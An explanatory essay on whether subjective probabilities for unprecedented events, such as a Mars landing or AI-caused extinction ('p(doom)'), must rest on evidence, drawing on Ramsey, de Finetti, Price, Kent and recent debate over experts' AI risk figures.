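# Can a subjective probability be a mere means of expression, free of evidence? The dispute and its bearing on arguments about risk

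## What does it mean to put a probability on something that has never happened?

A subjective probability, or credence, is a person's degree of belief in a claim, written as a number from 0 to 1 or as a percentage. Insurers and weather forecasters mostly take their probabilities from long records of similar cases. But people also put percentages on events with no record, such as people landing on Mars or artificial intelligence causing human extinction. Philosophers, statisticians and forecasters disagree about what such a percentage means and whether it must be based on evidence.

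A pair of cases from Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, shows where the trouble lies. An urn holds 400 white balls and 600 black ones. The probability of drawing a white ball is 40%, and anyone who doubts it can count the balls, or draw a hundred and find that close to 40 are white. Now somebody says there is a 45% probability that people will land on Mars before 2050. Here there is nothing to count and no draw to repeat. A speaker who put the chance at 45.11782% would sound unhinged, although a big enough urn could hold exactly that share of white balls. Alexander's imagined objector asks why plain 45% is any better, and suspects that the speaker made it up. (Alexander's own figure for Mars is 66%.)

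This question came into the news through p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans and that he put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". Shendruk (2026) quotes and attacks the post in *Stop trusting the extinction math*. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collected other people's figures. The safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%, Elon Musk around 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei 10% to 25%, while the AI scientist Yann LeCun considers doom far less likely than nuclear war. Some of that spread, though probably not all of it, may come from people answering different questions. Axios notes that "doom" means literal extinction to some and the collapse of civilisation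 or the loss of human control to others.

The written dispute predates the headlines. Vaden Masrani discussed the question in *Probabilities Without Measurements* (2020), the second post in a written exchange with a correspondent named Mauricio. Alexander's essay and Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* both appeared in 2024. Hickman, an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that August in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). The Cosmos Institute published Harry Law's essay *Not Even Wrong* on 27 February 2026. In May, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, issued Andrew Lohn's brief *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026).

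### Frequency and degree of belief

Much of the disagreement comes from an old dispute over what "probability" refers to. On the frequency reading, a probability is the share of cases in which an outcome occurs over a long run of similar trials. The Cosmos Institute essay gives the example of John Graunt, a London merchant who went through parish death records in 1662 and found that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Anyone with the same records could repeat his calculation. On this reading, a probability is a fact about the world, and a person can get it wrong.

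An event without precedent has no long-run frequency. Understanding Uncertainty's *Subjective degree of belief*, a page from a Cambridge University project on risk, gives the example of the first heart transplant patient, whom the surgeon gave a 70% chance of survival. On a strict frequency reading this statement had no meaning, because nobody had done the operation before and there was no survival rate for the 70% to describe. Even after the operation there would have been only one case, with a survival rate of either 0% or 100%. Someone might look instead at survival rates for other drastic operations, but it is hard to decide which operations count as similar.

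The patient presumably still understood the surgeon's probability. On the degree-of-belief reading, the surgeon was reporting how confident he was. Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy developed this reading independently, in writings that Understanding Uncertainty dates to 1926 and 1931. Other theorists had held that a given body of evidence makes exactly one degree of belief rational, a view that ran into contradictions. Ramsey and de Finetti dropped that requirement and treated a probability as a person's own assessment of how likely something is, given the evidence they have. Two people may therefore differ without either having made a mistake in arithmetic.

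The two readings are compatible. Ramsey himself conceded that coins and dice may also have an objective probability. Someone who knows what is in the urn and nothing else relevant will be 40% confident of drawing white, so the credence equals the frequency, whereas in the Mars case there is only a credence.

A credence can have a basis even without a frequency behind it. A reader commenting on the essay at the Cosmos Institute gave the example of a symmetrical die with 1,500 sides. The reader had never seen one thrown, but could still give each side a chance of 1 in 1,500 because the shape favours none of them. Another commenter replied that a die with so many sides might behave more like a ball, in which case the reasoning could fail. The 1 in 1,500 comes from a model of the die, so it isn't arbitrary, but the model may be wrong. The Mars case is harder than the urn or the die because it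 offers neither a record of past cases nor a symmetry to reason from.

### The working parts

A person's credences are coherent if, taken together, they obey the rules of probability. In a race that exactly one horse will win, the credences for the separate horses must add up to 1. Someone who is 45% confident of a Mars landing before 2050 must be 55% confident that there will be none, and cannot be 50% confident of a landing before 2040, because every landing before 2040 is also before 2050. How much freedom coherence leaves for any single credence is a separate question.

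Credences are also supposed to move when evidence arrives. The credence a person holds before taking a given piece of evidence into account is the prior, and the credence afterwards is the posterior. Bayes' rule connects them, and it is easiest to use with odds, where a credence of 75% becomes odds of 3 to 1. Write H for the claim, E for the evidence, and P(E | H) for the probability of the evidence if the claim is true. The probability that H and E both hold is P(H) × P(E | H), and the probability that E holds while H is false is P(not-H) × P(E | not-H). Once E is known, only these two possibilities remain, so the new odds on H are the first product divided by the second:

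P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

The posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

Suppose a friend tosses a fair coin to choose between two urns, the one with 400 white and 600 black balls and another with 800 white and 200 black, and does not reveal the choice. The prior odds on the second urn are 1 to 1. A ball is then drawn from the chosen urn, and it is white. The chance of drawing white is 80% from the second urn and 40% from the first, so the likelihood ratio is 2 and the odds on the second urn rise to 2 to 1, a credence of about 67%. If the ball is put back and the next draw is also white, the odds become 4 to 1, or 80%.

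The same sum works for Mars. Suppose someone starts with a credence of 45%, or odds of 9 to 11, in a landing before 2050. Then a crew flies around Mars in 2040 and comes home safely, and this person judges such a flight twice as probable if a landing will happen by that deadline as if it won't. The odds become 18 to 11, a credence of about 62%. Anyone could have got the 2 in the urn example by counting balls, but here both the 45% and the 2 are somebody's judgement.

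People have to state their credences before anyone can do any of this. Elicitation means getting them to do so as numbers, and the wording of the question can affect the answer. Lohn gives two typical questions: what is your estimate for p(doom), and what are the odds of a major AI catastrophe in the next five years? Only the second sets a deadline, and a major catastrophe can fall well short of doom, so one person could honestly give very different figures in response.

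Credences enter decisions mostly through expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A ticket with a 10% chance of winning £50, and otherwise worth nothing, has an expected value of £5. The mathematician Timothy Gowers reports a calculation of this kind in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). His colleague Jacob Tsimerman gave up mathematical research after winning a Fields Medal to work on AI safety, and wants other mathematicians to do the same. If they could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, Gowers writes, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, a thousandth of the world population of just over eight billion. The multiplication is correct, but the 0.1% is a supposition with no record of past extinctions to support it, and the result looks just as solid as it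 would with such a record.

### Making a belief known and giving a reason for it

Stating a probability might serve two purposes, which people on both sides of the dispute confuse. It can express a belief, showing what the speaker believes and how strongly. It can also support the belief, which would mean giving someone a reason to think the belief is true or the credence is right.

An example from Astral Codex Ten shows the difference between expressing a probability and supporting it, although Alexander uses it for another purpose. NASA, the European Space Agency and SpaceX hire a team of experts to find out whether people can reach Mars by 2050. The team discovers that every rocket anyone plans to use has a fatal flaw, and that better ones would take decades to invent. Its leader then reports a chance of about 5%. That figure expresses how confident she is after the findings, and the flaws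 in the rockets are the evidence for it. If she had sent only the figure, her clients would know how confident she was but would have learned nothing about rockets. They might still trust the figure because they trust her, but then they would be relying on her competence and would need some reason to believe in it.

Newspapers and social media posts usually give the number without the report. Hubinger's post presented the number as his own belief, with the words "I personally think". Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, complains that most non-technical people who hear "10%" from Anthropic's alignment science lead will take it for an expert estimate, although nobody has ever observed an extinction caused by AI. Shendruk objects that the figure sounds scientific and lends authority to a wild claim. Neither doubts that Hubinger believes what he wrote, but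 both object that the public receives an expression of belief as support for that belief.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on machine learning, puts the risk at 10% to 20%, but Axios quotes him telling CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is making "a wild guess" and reporting a gut feeling. According to Infobae's *El ‘padrino de la IA’ advierte sobre el desarrollo de esta tecnología* (2026), he told the Guardian that the aim of giving numbers is to say that the risk is serious, though nobody knows how serious. Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, replied to Hinton's figure that "just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific". This is a fair point about the figure's support, but Hinton had already said much the same himself.

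Remarks like Hinton's suggest a way to defend all such numbers. The argument is that a probability for an unprecedented event only expresses a belief, and whatever only expresses a belief does not need support from evidence. Therefore nothing need constrain the number, and 2% is as proper as 90% so long as the speaker means it. This is the strong thesis. It tempts defenders who are asked where they got their figure and would like to answer that it is only what they believe. It also suits some critics. Tim Harford, an economist and columnist, asks in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) why one should not "just make up a number", and if the strong thesis is right, there is no good answer to him. Alexander, the best-known defender of these numbers, does not hold the strong thesis. He calls a probability the output of a reasoning process, which may be weak or strong.

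The second step is the doubtful one. "I think the train leaves at noon" only expresses a belief, yet the timetable can show that the belief is false. Likewise, "I am 45% sure" can accurately report a credence that the speaker has no good reason to hold. Besides the claim that these numbers express beliefs, the strong thesis therefore needs the claim that no evidence can count against a number when the event has no precedent. Hinton doesn't seem to believe that, though he talks of guessing. NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* reports that he said on the BBC's Newsnight on 9 September 2026 that nobody knows how to estimate the risk, but also that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". The second remark implies that some estimates would be unreasonable, and none would be if nothing constrained the number.

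## What is a person doing when they say "there is a 20% chance"?

Suppose a river is running high and a woman tells her husband, "There is a 20% chance that it will flood tonight." Philosophers have offered three main accounts of what she is doing. She may be reporting her own state of mind, describing the world or the evidence, or expressing a credence without describing anything. The strong thesis starts from the claim that such a number only expresses a belief, so assessing it depends on which account is right and what would count as a mistake under each.

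### Reporting a state of mind

On the report account, the woman's sentence means "my credence that the river will flood tonight is 0.2". If she has some other credence, she is wrong, either because she is lying or because she has misjudged her own mind. Nothing about the river could show that she is wrong, which would suit the strong thesis very well.

The report account has trouble explaining how people disagree about probabilities. If her husband answers "No, it's 5%", he isn't denying that she is 20% confident. On the report account, each of them has said something true about themselves, so his "no" makes no sense. The philosopher Huw Price uses this objection in his Cambridge doctoral thesis, *The Problem of the Single Case* (1981). Someone who answers "that's false" usually accepts that the speaker has the attitude but refuses to share it.

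Seth Yalcin's *Epistemic Modals* (2007) raises a second difficulty. "It is raining and it might not be raining" sounds contradictory, even after the word "suppose". It is similarly hard to know how to suppose that it is raining and probably isn't. If "probably isn't" only reported the speaker's confidence, this would be easy, because one would just imagine feeling confident of a dry day while rain was falling, which is a common experience.

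People sometimes report their own confidence, but Hubinger's "I personally think" does not seem to do that. Price points out that openings such as "I promise that" and "I state that" rarely describe the speaker. A reader who called Hubinger's 10% far too high would be arguing about AI and extinction, not about what Hubinger thinks.

### Describing the world or the evidence

Perhaps, then, the woman is describing something outside her head. The simplest candidate is an objective chance, a physical fact about the river and the weather. On this view, she is wrong if the objective chance is not 20%. But people also give probabilities between 0 and 1 when they know the objective chance is either 0 or 1. Buchanan and Dogramaci (2024), in *Belief about Probability*, imagine that a fair coin toss decides whether the next coin tossed will have two heads or two tails. After the first toss, the objective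 chance of heads on the second is either 0 or 1, but anyone who has not seen the first result should still give heads on the second a probability of ½.

Buchanan and Dogramaci call this ½ an evidential probability, the degree to which a body of evidence supports a claim. They also argue that a credence is just a belief about evidential probability. On the usual view, a person who is 20% confident of a flood has an attitude towards the flood, and the 20% is the strength of that attitude. On their view, the 20% is part of what the person believes. The woman has an ordinary belief that the evidence supports a flood to degree 20%, and she is wrong if it supports some other figure.

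The next question is whose evidence counts. If she is talking about her evidence and her husband about his, they are no longer disagreeing. Buchanan and Dogramaci adopt the philosopher John MacFarlane's answer that anyone who assesses the statement should use the evidence they themselves have at the time. Two children in different time zones may both believe that it is noon, and only one of them is right, though neither has ever thought about time zones. Similarly, the truth of the woman's belief depends on evidence, though her belief isn't about anyone's evidence. If her husband has read the gauge upstream, and everything he knows supports 5%, he should judge her claim of 20% false.

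This preserves the disagreement, but it also means that by breakfast the woman should call her own 20% false, however sensible it was the night before. Everyone then knows whether the river flooded, and relative to that knowledge the probability is close to 0 or 1. Buchanan and Dogramaci accept that people ought to disagree with perfectly rational views they held earlier. Still, few forecasters would say that every figure except 0% and 100% turns out to have been false.

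Their best argument comes from the way people talk. Someone who says that rain is very likely speaks no more assertively than someone who says that it is unlikely, so the degree of likelihood must be part of what they assert. A listener who trusts the speaker can also reply "I believe what you said", which would be strange if what was said were not something a person can believe.

Wolfgang Schwarz is not persuaded that a high credence is a belief that the evidential probability is high. In *Are credences beliefs about probability?*, he asks us to imagine someone who accepts bets on a claim and says that they are confident of it, but who judges that the evidence makes it improbable. This person may be irrational, but we can understand the description, which we could not do if the two states were the same. Schwarz thinks the definition builds in a disputed norm, that a credence ought to match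 the evidence. He offers a repair that drops evidence and makes "the probability is 20%" true or false relative to any assignment of probabilities. He then asks what believing this could amount to, other than having a credence of 20%.

Sarah Moss's book *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018) also puts the probability into what the speaker believes and asserts, but without making it a description of evidence. Easwaran (2018) explains in his review, *Probabilistic Knowledge*, that she replaces the proposition, the traditional object of belief, with "probabilistic content". *On What Probabilistic Knowledge Could Not Be*, a critical reading of the book, gives the content of the claim that P has a probability of .6 as {µ : µ(P) = .6}, the set of all probability measures µ that give P the value .6. The content of the woman's sentence would be the set of all measures that give a flood the value .2. Buchanan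 and Dogramaci complain that Moss can explain when a belief with such a content is true only by saying, for example, that the belief that rain is likely is true if rain is likely. But Moss also holds that people can know the same contents that they believe and assert, as Greco explains in *Review of Probabilistic Knowledge, by Sarah Moss*. So if Moss is right, the woman can fall short by not knowing what she claims.

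### Expressing a credence

The expressive account goes back to the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin. In a 1950 paper, which Price quotes, Toulmin wrote that to say "Probably p" is to assert p "guardedly and/or with reservations". Someone who says "I shall probably come" commits himself to less than if he had said "I shall come". Botting (2018) restates the idea in *Toulmin's modal qualifiers*. Someone who says that it will probably rain, he says, asserts that it will rain, and "probably" shows how far they commit themselves without adding to what they assert.

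Toulmin was the philosopher who did most to launch the expressive account, but he still thought that people need grounds to say "probably". *The Uses of Argument* (1958) separates mistaken claims from improper ones. A claim is mistaken if things turn out otherwise. It is improper if the speaker lacked grounds when making it, whatever happens later.

Price accepted the general idea but disliked the phrase "guarded assertion". An official who is certain that the minister will resign may say "probably" out of caution. He is guarding an assertion, but he is not expressing partial confidence. The phrase also does not suit low and middling probabilities. It is unclear whether "there is a 50% chance of a flood" would be a guarded assertion that the river will flood or that it won't.

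Price calls such a statement a partial assertion. An ordinary assertion, when it succeeds, passes a belief from the speaker to the listener, and a partial assertion passes on a partial belief in the same way. The woman is 20% confident of a flood and says so, and her listener becomes 20% confident too. For this to work, Price says, she must be sincere, and the listener must understand her language, identify what she said, think her honest and trust her judgement on the matter. The listener must also not already hold the belief, and must not think that he has better evidence. This last condition matters more for partial beliefs than for full ones. Her husband fails it because he has a reading from the gauge, which he thinks is better evidence. He understands her, but he does not adopt her 20% and expresses his own 5% instead.

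So the expressive account can explain the disagreement without a fact about chances for the two of them to disagree about. The woman may still be wrong, either because she is insincere and her credence isn't 0.2, or because her credence is one she ought not to have, if there are standards for credences. But whether the river floods can't by itself make her wrong, since 20% leaves room for both outcomes.

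Price admits that even he finds the account counter-intuitive. People say "the doctor stated that my chances are excellent" and "that's false", as if probability judgements were ordinary assertions. He replies that the everyday words are older than the philosophers' categories and need not match them. If zoologists had overlooked bats and defined birds as winged vertebrates, "bats have wings" would still be good English, and nobody would need to explain it by saying that bats resemble birds. Price later published *Does 'probably' modify sense?* (1983) on the subject. Yalcin more recently named the position credal expressivism.

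### "If a flood is likely, we should leave"

Someone who says "If a flood is likely, we should leave" has not expressed any confidence in a flood. They may think one very unlikely. Yet the word "likely" surely has its usual meaning. Peter Geach and John Searle both built a general objection on cases like this, and Price devoted a chapter to it. Geach's version concerns a simple argument:

If a flood is likely, we should leave.
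A flood is likely.
So we should leave.

The argument is plainly valid. But if the second line expresses a credence and the first doesn't, "a flood is likely" seems to mean something different in each, and the conclusion should not follow. Searle made a version of this objection about translation. Expressivists about "good" had held that people use the word to commend things, and Searle pointed out that "if this is good, we ought to buy it" does not mean "if I commend this, we ought to buy it".

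Price answers that a conditional expresses a readiness to infer. Someone who says "if a flood is likely, we should leave" is disposed to conclude that they should leave if they become highly confident of a flood. In the second line of the argument they express that confidence, and the disposition then leads them to the conclusion. The speaker is not reporting anything about themselves at either step, and the philosopher L. J. Cohen had shown why the account must not treat them as doing so. Suppose that if I were to assert guardedly that it will be cloudy this afternoon, I would also agree that my forecasts are excessively cautious. It does not follow that if clouds are probable this afternoon, my forecasts are too cautious. Price can distinguish these conditionals because in the first I infer something from noticing that I am making a cautious forecast, and in the second from being confident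 of clouds.

Yalcin replies with an account of what the sentences mean. He evaluates them against bodies of information as well as the facts. To assess the conditional, a listener considers only bodies of information on which a flood is likely, and asks whether leaving is right given those. "Likely" then has the same meaning in the conditional as in the simple sentence, and the expressive part of the account concerns only what speakers do when they utter the simple sentence by itself.

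Buchanan and Dogramaci also apply the objection to someone who has a higher credence in rain than in rain or snow. This person has obviously gone wrong. If credences are beliefs about probabilities, the fault is that the two beliefs cannot both be true. If they are attitudes of different strengths, their contents (rain, and rain or snow) are consistent, so the expressivist has to find the fault in how the attitudes combine. Expressivists seem able to do this, since there are well-known arguments that credences ought to obey the rules of probability, although Buchanan and Dogramaci find it odd that so many of those arguments rest on decision theory.

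I don't think embedding refutes the expressive account, but it does make the account more complicated than "she is only saying how she feels". The choice between Price's view and Buchanan and Dogramaci's remains open. Either way, we have to give up the account that best suited the strong thesis, on which the woman is reporting her own mind and her husband cannot contradict her.

### Words and percentages

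In his essay for Astral Codex Ten, Alexander says that numbers are a convenient way to express how likely something is. Everyone allows an expert to call something unlikely, but "very unlikely" covers prospects as different as reaching Pluto by 2050 and reaching the Andromeda galaxy. "Likely" and "unlikely" give a speaker two options, adding "very" and "somewhat" makes four, and whole percentages give about a hundred. A space agency might well act differently on a 5% chance of a Mars landing than on a 25% chance, and if an adviser calls both unlikely, the agency has to guess which one the adviser means.

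Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates, described an early case of this problem in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). A 1951 intelligence estimate had warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". When a State Department official asked him what the phrase meant, Kent said he personally put the odds at about 65/35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had all agreed on the wording, and their odds ranged from 20/80 to 80/20.

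Kent proposed fixing the words to numbers. "Almost certain" would mean 93%, give or take about 6 points, "probable" 75%, give or take about 12, "probably not" 30%, give or take about 10, and "almost certainly not" 7%, give or take about 5. No phrase covers a 15% chance, which falls between the last two ranges. Without fixed numbers, people still interpreted the words differently decades later. Richards Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) describes an exercise in which 23 NATO officers put percentages on such phrases. They agreed fairly well about "better than even" and differed widely on most of the others.

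The best-known case is the Bay of Pigs. Early in 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewed the CIA's plan to land Cuban exiles in Cuba, and told the government that it had a "fair chance" of success. The landing that April failed within three days. According to Peter Wyden's history *Bay of Pigs* (1979), David Gray, the general in charge of the review, later said that his group had given the plan about a 30% chance of success, and that by "fair" they had meant "not too good". The report did not include the figure. Gray was recalling it many years after a disaster that he had reason to say he foresaw, and nobody knows whether Kennedy would have cancelled the landing if he had seen it. But the case is still a strong example of a phrase that a reader could take as encouragement when its author meant it as a warning.

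However, words can show whether the speaker thinks the chance is big enough to matter, an advantage that Alexander passes over. A surgeon who calls a 2% risk of death "a real possibility" is telling the patient to take it seriously, which "2%" alone would not do.

There is also a limit to how much the hundred grades can help. They increase what a language can distinguish, and the speaker's mind may not be so finely divided. Buchanan and Dogramaci observe that people can easily tell that they have a high credence in something, but can rarely tell exactly how high. Perhaps often there is nothing more exact to find. Conan Doyle wrote that Sherlock Holmes was tall without giving his height to the inch, and so there is no exact height for a reader to discover. Someone whose confidence is like this and who says 23% has chosen the 3 for the sake of having a number. (Whether the last digit carries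 information is something that forecasters' records can test.)

### Why a freely chosen number expresses nothing

Alexander's argument needs a scale that speaker and listener share, though the scale itself is arbitrary. Schwarz notes that we measure credences from 0 to 1 by convention, and could use 0 to 100 or logarithms instead. Setting the freezing point of water at 0 degrees was arbitrary in the same way, but that doesn't allow a person reading a thermometer to report any number they like.

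One way to state the convention for credences is that "20%" means the speaker is as confident of the event as of drawing a white ball from an urn with 200 white balls and 800 black. A listener who knows this can infer the speaker's confidence from the number, because a more confident speaker would have given a higher one. Price includes the same dependence in his account of assertion, in which a sincere speaker would not have made the assertion without having the belief.

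Now suppose that the woman by the river chooses her number freely. She says 20%, but would as readily have said 2% or 90%, with no change in how confident she was. Her listener assumes that she is following the convention, so he thinks he has learned how confident she is, but he has not. If any number would have done, she was not expressing a credence. So someone who defends a number as "only a means of expression" cannot also claim to be free to choose any number. She might still be expressing something vaguer, such as alarm, as Hinton's account of his own numbers suggests, but then she could just as well have said "I am alarmed".

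A defender of the strong thesis can reasonably reply that the convention ties the number to the woman's state of mind, however that state arose. If she has only a bare feeling about the river, and its strength is about what the convention matches with 20%, then she has followed the convention and expressed herself accurately, even though her number rests on no evidence.

"Feeling" is probably the wrong word. Ramsey had already observed that people often have practically no feeling about the things they believe most firmly, because they take them for granted. Buchanan and Dogramaci add that a pain or a sensation of cold has a definite intensity that the person notices, while most credences do not. What people do is a more reliable sign of their credences. If the woman says 20% but would sleep in the cellar for a very small reward, she is not 20% confident of a flood in any sense that matters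 to her neighbours. Her listener can therefore check her number against what she is willing to do, instead of relying only on her word.

But the reply still holds after this correction. The woman's disposition to stay out of the cellar can be as groundless as a feeling, and she can report it on the agreed scale even if it isn't based on any facts about the river. The convention only rules out numbers that misreport a person's credence, so it can't make the credence itself wrong given her evidence.

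## Do the rules of probability let a credence take any value?

The woman by the river may accurately report a credence that she ought not to have. Critics tend to call such numbers arbitrary, but they use the word for at least four different faults. Harford could mean any of them when he asks why one should not "just make up a number".

He could mean that no rule constrains the number, which is the strong thesis. He could mean that the evidence doesn't settle the number, as a glance at a grey sky may rule out 1% and 95% for rain without favouring 30% over 40%. He could also mean that the speaker can't explain the number, like a ferryman who looks at the river, says "one in five", and has no idea how he reached that number. Or he could mean that the speaker doesn't believe the number, like a press officer who says 20% because that figure is on her briefing sheet.

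A number can have one of these faults without the others. The ferryman may base his figure on forty years of floods without being able to explain it, while the press officer may be able to explain at length a figure she doesn't believe. Alexander defends numbers that their speakers can't fully explain. The Mars experts in his essay for Astral Codex Ten build no model and "just intuitively notice" the problems and how they add up. He adds that people who build models also need informal judgement to decide how far to trust each one. He is defending the use of reasoning that nobody has written down, which doesn't justify choosing numbers without any reasoning.

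### Credence as a price

De Finetti defined a credence by the price at which a person would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if people land on Mars before 2050 and nothing otherwise. Someone whose price is 45p has a credence of 45% in the landing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* lists several difficulties with this definition. Some people refuse to bet, and others will buy only for less than they would sell for. A pound matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. A bet can also affect its own outcome, since a large bet on sleeping well tonight may keep the bettor awake.

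Betting on extinction poses a further problem, because nobody could collect the winnings. The philosophers Colin Howson and Peter Urbach avoid most of these problems by identifying a credence with the price a person considers fair for a bet, whether or not they would ever make it.

Ramsey worked from choices in general, and so did the American statistician Leonard Savage in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Suppose someone cannot decide between getting A for certain and a gamble that gives B if X happens and C if it doesn't. If u stands for how much they value each outcome, their credence in X is

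P(X) = [u(A) − u(C)] / [u(B) − u(C)]

Suppose someone is indifferent between getting A for certain and a gamble that gives them B if X is true and C if it is false. If A is worth 20 to them, B 100 and C nothing, their credence in X is 0.2, though they have never had to state a number. Savage proved that if all of a person's preferences obey certain axioms, exactly one set of probabilities fits those preferences, assuming the person always prefers the option with the higher expected value.

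All three men thought probability was personal, but none thought it was free of rules. Angelini (2016) explains that de Finetti rejected the step from "everything is subjective" to "everything is arbitrary". In de Finetti's view, the theory of probability determines which sets of opinions are formally admissible, and any reasons for thinking one admissible opinion better than another lie outside the theory. A person can accept this and still believe that there are plenty of such reasons.

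Ramsey sought a standard for judging credences beyond whether they are consistent with one another. He imagined a man who infers that a toadstool is unwholesome when he sees that it is yellow. Ramsey held that the best credence for this man would in general equal the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. If seven in ten are, a man with a credence of 10% has a bad habit of inference, even if his credences are consistent. This standard is clear for toadstools, but for events without precedent it is much less clear which habit to assess, or on what cases.

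### A sure loss

A Dutch book is a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. Masrani gives the simplest example in *The Credence Assumption*, the third post in his exchange. Someone has a credence of 0.9 in a claim and 0.9 in its denial, so they will pay 90 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if the claim is true, and another 90 cents for one that returns a dollar if it is false. Exactly one ticket will win, so they pay $1.80, receive $1.00 and lose 80 cents.

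Ramsey thought the loss was a symptom of a worse problem, one that remains even if the person declines to bet with strangers. Together the two tickets pay a dollar, since one of them must win. This person values that dollar at $1.80 as two tickets and at $1.00 as a banknote, so their choice depends on how somebody describes the offer.

Such a set of bets exists against anyone whose credences break the rules of probability. In 1955 John Kemeny proved the converse, that nobody can make a Dutch book against a person whose credences obey those rules. The argument also needs this result, because the threat of a sure loss would be no reason to be coherent if coherent people faced it too.

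The philosopher James Joyce reached the same requirement without appealing to money. He treated credences as estimates of truth, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. One common measure of their inaccuracy adds up the squares of the errors. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.9 in a claim and 0.9 in its negation. Whether the claim is true or false, one credence is off by 0.1 and the other by 0.9, and the squares sum to 0.82. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would give 0.5 in both cases, so they are more accurate either way. Joyce proved in 1998 that for every incoherent set of credences there is a coherent set that is more accurate whichever claims are true.

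Suppose two people disagree about whether AI will cause human extinction this century. Anna's credence is 0.1% and Ben's is 99%. Anna will pay 0.1 cents for a ticket on extinction and 99.9 cents for a ticket against it. Ben will pay 99 cents for the first and 1 cent for the second. Each pays exactly a dollar for the pair and receives a dollar whatever happens, so neither faces a sure loss. Anna's credence is closer to the truth if humanity survives and Ben's is closer if it doesn't, so neither is less accurate than the other in every outcome. Both are coherent, as is anyone with a credence in between.

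Many followers of de Finetti require only that people's credences be coherent and that people update them on new evidence by Bayes' rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this "a permissive epistemology" and notes that it would let a reader be certain that the sentence they are reading rules the universe. Some philosophers also forbid a credence of 0 in anything possible. This hardly seems to improve matters, because a reader could still be 99.9% confident that the sentence rules the universe but could not give that idea a credence of 0.

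So coherence alone lets any single credence take any value, but everyone has many credences, and they have to fit together. If Ben is 99% confident that AI will kill everyone before 2101, he cannot be more than 1% confident that anyone will be drawing a pension in 2101. He must also be at least 99% confident that somebody will build an AI capable of killing everyone. If he is only 80% confident of that, the two credences are incoherent together, and a critic can show him this without any record of past extinctions. Ben can respond by raising the 80%, and he can always keep his 99% coherently if he is willing to adjust everything else he believes. But the critic will at least have made him say more about AI than he did when he gave his number.

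### Known chances and total ignorance

To rule out Ben or Anna, then, one needs some further constraint. The least controversial is probably the Principal Principle, which David Lewis proposed in 1980. If C is a reasonable person's credence before any inquiry, and ch(A) is the objective chance of A, then

C(A | ch(A) = x) = x

Someone who knows that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and knows nothing else about the toss, should be 50% confident of heads. The second condition is needed because someone who has already seen the coin land heads should not stay at 50%. Lewis called such information inadmissible, but exactly what counts as inadmissible has proved hard to define. Weirich (2015), in *The Subjective Statistician*, also warns that such principles may conflict with ordinary updating.

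For Mars or AI, the more serious problem is that nobody knows the objective chance, if there is one. People can still use the Principal Principle to combine their guesses about it. Someone who is 50% confident that the chance of extinction is 10%, and 50% confident that it is 30%, should have a credence of 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 30%, or 20%. But this only replaces a question about extinction with a question about the chance of extinction, which is no easier to answer.

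Another proposal is the principle of indifference, the rule that people should give equal probabilities to possibilities when they have no more reason to expect one than another. If someone knows only that a prize is behind one of three doors, they should give each door a probability of 1/3. Alexander relies on the same idea when he says that someone with zero knowledge of whether AI could destroy the world should put the probability at 50%.

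Alexander starts with three cases. The first is a fair coin, and the second is a coin that may be biased in an unknown direction. The third is an unspecified process that might be a coin, a roulette wheel or a presidential election. He has sorted its outcomes into two groups and called one of them "heads" without revealing which. He gives heads a probability of 50% in all three cases, and he is right, because however lopsided the process is, you have no idea whether the likely outcome or the unlikely one is called "heads".

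But in the question about AI, we know the labels. One outcome is the destruction of the world and the other is everything else. The answer then depends on how we divide the possibilities. If they are "AI destroys the world" and "it doesn't", destruction gets 1/2. If they are "AI destroys the world", "AI takes control but leaves people alive" and "neither", it gets 1/3. If they are "AI destroys the world before 2050", "AI destroys it between 2050 and 2100" and "it does neither", destruction this century gets 2/3. A person who knew nothing would have no reason to prefer one list to another.

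Finding the natural list does not always help. For example, a factory might make cubes with sides of up to one foot. If every length is equally likely, the probability that the next cube has a side of half a foot or less is 1/2. But such a cube has faces of a quarter of a square foot or less, so if every area is equally likely, the probability is 1/4. The same cube has a volume of an eighth of a cubic foot or less, so if every volume is equally likely, the probability is 1/8.

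The physicist Edwin Jaynes tried to rescue the principle by requiring that equivalent versions of a problem get the same answer. In some problems, but not all, only one assignment of probabilities meets this requirement. Jaynes also championed a more general rule, maximum entropy, under which people should choose the probabilities that contain the least information beyond what they know. If a die is rigged so that 1 and 6 never come up, the rule gives 1/4 to each of the other four faces. Weirich notes that this rule also gives different results when the possibilities are set out differently.

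Alexander does not really need the 50%. He thinks that most people object to it because they know quite a lot. Most technologies do not destroy the world, and the world has survived for a very long time, so the probability should start low. But AI seems more likely to destroy the world than a new way of cracking walnuts, so its probability should not start quite as low as for technologies in general. This is reasonable, but the reasons now come from evidence, and they don't determine how much higher the probability should be for AI than for a new way of cracking walnuts.

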